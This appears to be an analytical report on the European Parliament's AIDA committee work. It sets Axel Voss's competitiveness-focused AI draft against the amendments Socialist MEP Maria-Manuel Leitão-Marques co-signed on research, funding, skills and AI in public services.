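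The Act is in line with amendment 566 on citizen scoring. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned social scoring only by public authorities, but the final law also bans it for private companies. Others had pressed for the same change, so this doesn't prove that the AIDA amendment had any effect. The Act also prohibits live facial recognition in public spaces, with exceptions such as urgent investigations of kidnapping or terrorism, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*.

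The 2026 revision began in November 2025, when the Commission proposed moving more supervision to EU level. The AI Office would supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities would still supervise most other systems. The Commission again proposed strengthening its own department rather than creating a separate agency.

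## What did she seek on competitiveness and public administration?

The Socialists had mostly tried to make Voss's draft stricter on supervision and rights, but they accepted much more of what he wrote about the economy. Leitão-Marques co-signed amendments on research and industry that supported his aim of making Europe more competitive in AI but added conditions about who should have a say and where the money should go. Her views on AI in public services come mainly from her work outside AIDA.

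### Voss's case that Europe was losing

Voss began his draft by describing a "global tech race" in which Europe had fallen behind after centuries of setting international standards. He called the race a "fight for survival" and warned that the EU could become a "digital colony" of China, the US and other states. Only eight of the top 200 digital companies were based in the EU. He also argued that Europe's high wages and generous welfare systems depended on its competitiveness, which was probably his best argument for Socialists.

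He then spent 24 paragraphs comparing the EU with the US and China. These are the main figures in the European Parliament's text of the draft:

| Measure | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2018 | €3.4 billion | €31 billion | €21 billion |
| Venture capital and private equity | €1.2 billion | €12.3 billion | €4.8 billion |
| Annual public investment in AI | €1 billion | €5.1 billion | up to €6.8 billion |
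| Research spending by software and computer firms, 2019 | €12.5 billion | €100 billion | €20 billion |
| Share of AI start-ups | 22% | 40% | 11% |
| Companies among the 100 leading in AI | 4 | the vast majority | 3 |
| Acquisitions of AI companies, 2020 | 30 | 130 | 3 |

The gap in money is wide, although none of the figures is adjusted for the size of the three economies. The last three rows fit Voss's argument less well. He concluded that the EU was behind both rivals "in virtually every category", but by his own count the EU had twice China's share of start-ups, one more leading company and ten times as many acquisitions.

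Voss thought the EU was ahead on regulation. He wanted it to "quadruple efforts" on research, skills, infrastructure and investment, and to use an early AI law to influence international standards.

Voss blamed Europe's lag on low investment, a shortage of skills and 27 separate national AI strategies, but also on strict data protection and other regulatory burdens. How far a Socialist could agree with him depended on which of these mattered most. Governments can spend more without weakening anyone's rights, but if regulation is the main problem, each new safeguard may make matters worse. Most of Voss's figures concern money, and he gave none for what data protection had cost European developers.

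### The objection to the race

The draft had a "rocky start", according to Bertuzzi (2022), a journalist who covered the committee's vote. Progressive groups thought Voss focused too much on international competition and presented Europe's decline as inevitable. Bertuzzi attributes this criticism to the groups, not to Leitão-Marques.

Voss answered that the values his critics wanted to protect were also at stake. When he presented the draft to the committee, he warned that without action EU values would "be marginalised" and European companies "sidelined", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft ‘Voss’ report presented to European Parliament*. He pointed to the investments that China and the US had already made.

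A character limit partly explains the draft's emphasis. Voss wrote in his explanatory statement that it had forced him to leave out many policy recommendations, which he planned to table later as amendments. The complete version, which he put on his own website, runs to 55 pages instead of 37. Still, he chose to cut recommendations rather than the long comparison with China and the US.

The final text is calmer. In the European Parliament's summary of the committee's report, "global competition" has replaced "global tech race". But the assessment of the EU's position hardly changed. According to the European Parliament's summary of the plenary text, the resolution still describes the EU as lagging behind China and the US and warns that undemocratic actors may set future technological standards. Agence Europe's *Roadmap for artificial intelligence, Axel Voss’ report adopted in European Parliament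 committee* describes a plan to close the gap by 2030 while protecting fundamental rights and democracies. Both the EPP and most Socialists could support that.

### From universities to business, and to the public

Paragraph 140 of the draft asked the Commission to improve the transfer of knowledge from AI research to business. Voss suggested business networks, regulatory sandboxes, and university contact points with legal staff and business consultants. A researcher with a promising medical algorithm, for instance, may not know how to license it or start a company.

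Eva Kaili, Leitão-Marques and three other Socialists kept all of this in Amendment 1110 and added a sentence asking the Commission to improve the exchange between AI research and society as well (European Parliament, *Ändringsförslag 1109*, 2021, the Swedish edition of the last volume). They suggested citizens' panels, platforms for science and society, and public involvement in setting the agenda for AI research.

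Giving the public a say in the research agenda would have been the biggest change, because it could have affected what scientists study. Panels and platforms might only have explained finished research. People might have asked for more work on care for the elderly, for example, and less on advertising. But the amendment does not specify who would choose the panels or whether funding bodies would have to follow their advice, so its effect could have been large or small.

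Leitão-Marques also signed amendment 1112 to the same paragraph, with Brando Benifei as first signatory. It stressed a smooth transition from universities to industry and the value of having the two close together. This is a common argument for industrial clusters, and one Voss could also have made.

Other groups wanted bigger changes to paragraph 140. In amendment 1111, The Left proposed replacing it with a warning that sandboxes would let private companies test AI without meeting every data protection requirement. Andrus Ansip and seven Renew colleagues wanted sandboxes where companies could experiment in an unregulated area. The two Socialist amendments kept Voss's sandboxes and added no safeguards, which is surprising given how much the same members wanted to tighten elsewhere.

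In the next paragraph, Voss asked for a public-private partnership on AI, European data centres, large testing sites and EU money for pilot projects in the member states. The Left wanted to delete only the partnership. In amendment 1115, Benifei, Leitão-Marques and seven other Socialists kept everything except the money for pilot projects. They gave no reason for that cut, which is hard to see as a condition on competitiveness.

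### One research centre or a network?

Voss also wanted an AI "lighthouse", a leading European centre for AI research, funded with about €1 billion a year for ten years. Leitão-Marques signed two competing rewrites of his paragraph on the centre.

Amendment 1123, led by Benifei, supported the lighthouse and kept the idea of testing AI in sandboxes there, but it removed the €1 billion and asked only for a larger long-term investment plan. Amendment 1124, led by Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, kept the €1 billion but dropped the sandboxes. Leitão-Marques signed both, so her signatures do not show which version she preferred on either point.

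Both amendments, however, made the lighthouse "distributed", meaning a network of research centres in different places. One of them, amendment 1124, would have built it on existing and future regional centres, with a shared plan for basic and applied research. In amendment 1119, Voss and 15 EPP colleagues instead wanted Europe to concentrate its resources in a single region chosen by leading experts.

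A single centre might attract more talented researchers and private investors, as the EPP members argued. Voss had complained in his draft that Europe's talent, capital and research were too scattered. A network would use existing laboratories and give more regions a share of the money. But if each centre kept its own priorities, the network could preserve the fragmentation that worried Voss. The shared plan in amendment 1124 was meant to prevent this.

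The wording of amendment 1124 probably did not come from Leitão-Marques. Henna Virkkunen of the EPP tabled almost the same text alone, as amendment 1121, but kept the sandboxes, so someone had evidently shared a draft across party lines. Virkkunen had also signed Voss's amendment against a distributed network.

As with supervision, Leitão-Marques's name does not come first on any of these five economic amendments.

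### Money, skills and data outside AIDA

Leitão-Marques had already dealt with many of these questions in another own-initiative report, 2020/2216(INI), on the digital single market and AI for consumers. The internal market committee led the report, and the industry and women's rights committees contributed opinions. She was shadow rapporteur for the women's rights committee's opinion.

Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2020/2216(INI)* lists 77 amendments under her name. At least two were joint, because they also appear in Parltrack's *70 Amendments of Adriana MALDONADO LÓPEZ related to 2020/2216(INI)*, where one is dated December 2020 and the other January 2021. This work therefore overlapped with her time on AIDA but preceded Voss's draft.

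Amendment 46 in the industry committee is the most useful of the 77. It recognises, as Voss did, that the EU "is lagging behind in the AI global competition", but it describes services for citizens and businesses as "a global market segment in which the EU can lead", provided that it respects fundamental rights, ethics and legal safeguards. On this view, strong protections could help to sell European services because customers would trust them. The amendment offers no evidence that enough customers would choose a product for that reason. Voss made a similar assumption when he wrote of exporting "trustworthy AI".

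She also sought more public money. In Amendment 64 in the internal market committee, she regretted that three EU programmes, including Digital Europe and Horizon Europe, did not have larger budgets. Voss later also called the funding for Digital Europe insufficient.

The amendments on skills cite the figure that 42 per cent of people in the EU lacked basic digital skills, which Voss would also use. They call for closer links between education and the needs of companies, university networks to help European businesses attract talent, retraining, particularly for workers in small firms, and a right for employees to know where and how their data is collected. Amendment 32 in the industry committee stated that small companies face mostly the same barriers to using AI as to using digital technology at all. For example, a business that keeps its records on paper has little data for an AI system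 to use.

In the women's rights committee, she put more emphasis on who benefits from the industry. Amendment 11 stated that women made up 30 per cent of entrepreneurs but received only 2 per cent of non-bank financing. Another amendment proposed EU funds for digital projects led by women, and proposed that public bodies consider a company's gender balance when buying technology from it. Because she was shadow rapporteur, these amendments are more likely than most to reflect her own priorities.

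One amendment in that committee, also relevant to her later remarks about bias, attributed gender bias in AI to human prejudice that the "design, input and use" of a system can reproduce and magnify. Parliament adopted the final resolution in May 2021, so she had supported this idea before Voss wrote his draft.

She wanted a larger data market without weaker privacy rules. An amendment on the European data strategy, listed in Parltrack's *29 Amendments of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2020/2217(INI)*, called for a "veritable single market for data" that took account of the GDPR and protected consumers. Voss also wanted a single market for data, but he saw differing interpretations of data protection law, and some of the GDPR's principles, as obstacles to AI.

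Parliament adopted the resolution on AI for consumers by 571 votes to 17, with 105 abstentions, according to Parltrack. The resolution's summary combines respect for fundamental rights, consumer protection and data protection with encouragement for innovation. Members disagreed mainly about how much protection to require, and few objected to the combination in general.

### AI in public services

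Voss's draft had little on public administration. In paragraph 146, he asked member states to provide personalised, user-friendly digital services based on AI at every level of government, and to make them work across borders. He wanted up to 80 per cent of EU citizens to use digital government services within five years. In his conclusions, he wrote that public bodies should "lead by example" in using AI, so that citizens would learn to trust it.

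A target for how many people use an online service is a poor measure of how good the service is. If an office closes its counter, more people will apply online, including those who find it harder and would rather speak to somebody.

Leitão-Marques had supported a different approach to trust in the work on 2020/2216(INI), outside AIDA. Amendment 33 in the industry committee called for people always to be responsible for decisions, and for anyone dealing with an automated system to be able to ask for human control, so that an official could check and correct the result. It described transparency about the algorithm's logic as especially important in public services. Someone refused housing benefit, for example, would need to know why and be able to reach an official with the power to change the decision.

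This is a reasonable demand to make of a public authority, because a citizen who dislikes the tax office's system can't switch to another tax office. Voss was more cautious about transparency in general. He wrote that it might not be possible in every case, and that the law should balance it against companies' trade secrets.

Human control also has limits. Voss noted in his section on security that a very accurate system can lead people to trust it more than their own judgement. An official with hundreds of cases to review may approve whatever the system recommends. The safeguard in amendment 33 would work only if the official had enough time, information and authority to disagree, and the amendment mentions none of these.

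She supported the use of AI by public bodies. Amendment 79 in the industry committee called on the Commission to consult different sectors and prepare an action plan for developing and adopting AI, with priority for healthcare, rural administrations and public service operators. This request closely follows a promise in the Commission's 2020 White Paper, so it mainly shows that she supported an existing plan.

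She was also a shadow rapporteur on two other files about public administration, both outside AIDA. One was 2021/2161(INL), on digitalisation and administrative law, the law that governs how public authorities make decisions. The other was the Interoperable Europe Act, which became law in 2024 and aims to help public authorities in different countries exchange data and share digital tools. These roles show a continuing interest in how governments use technology, although she held them on behalf of her political group.
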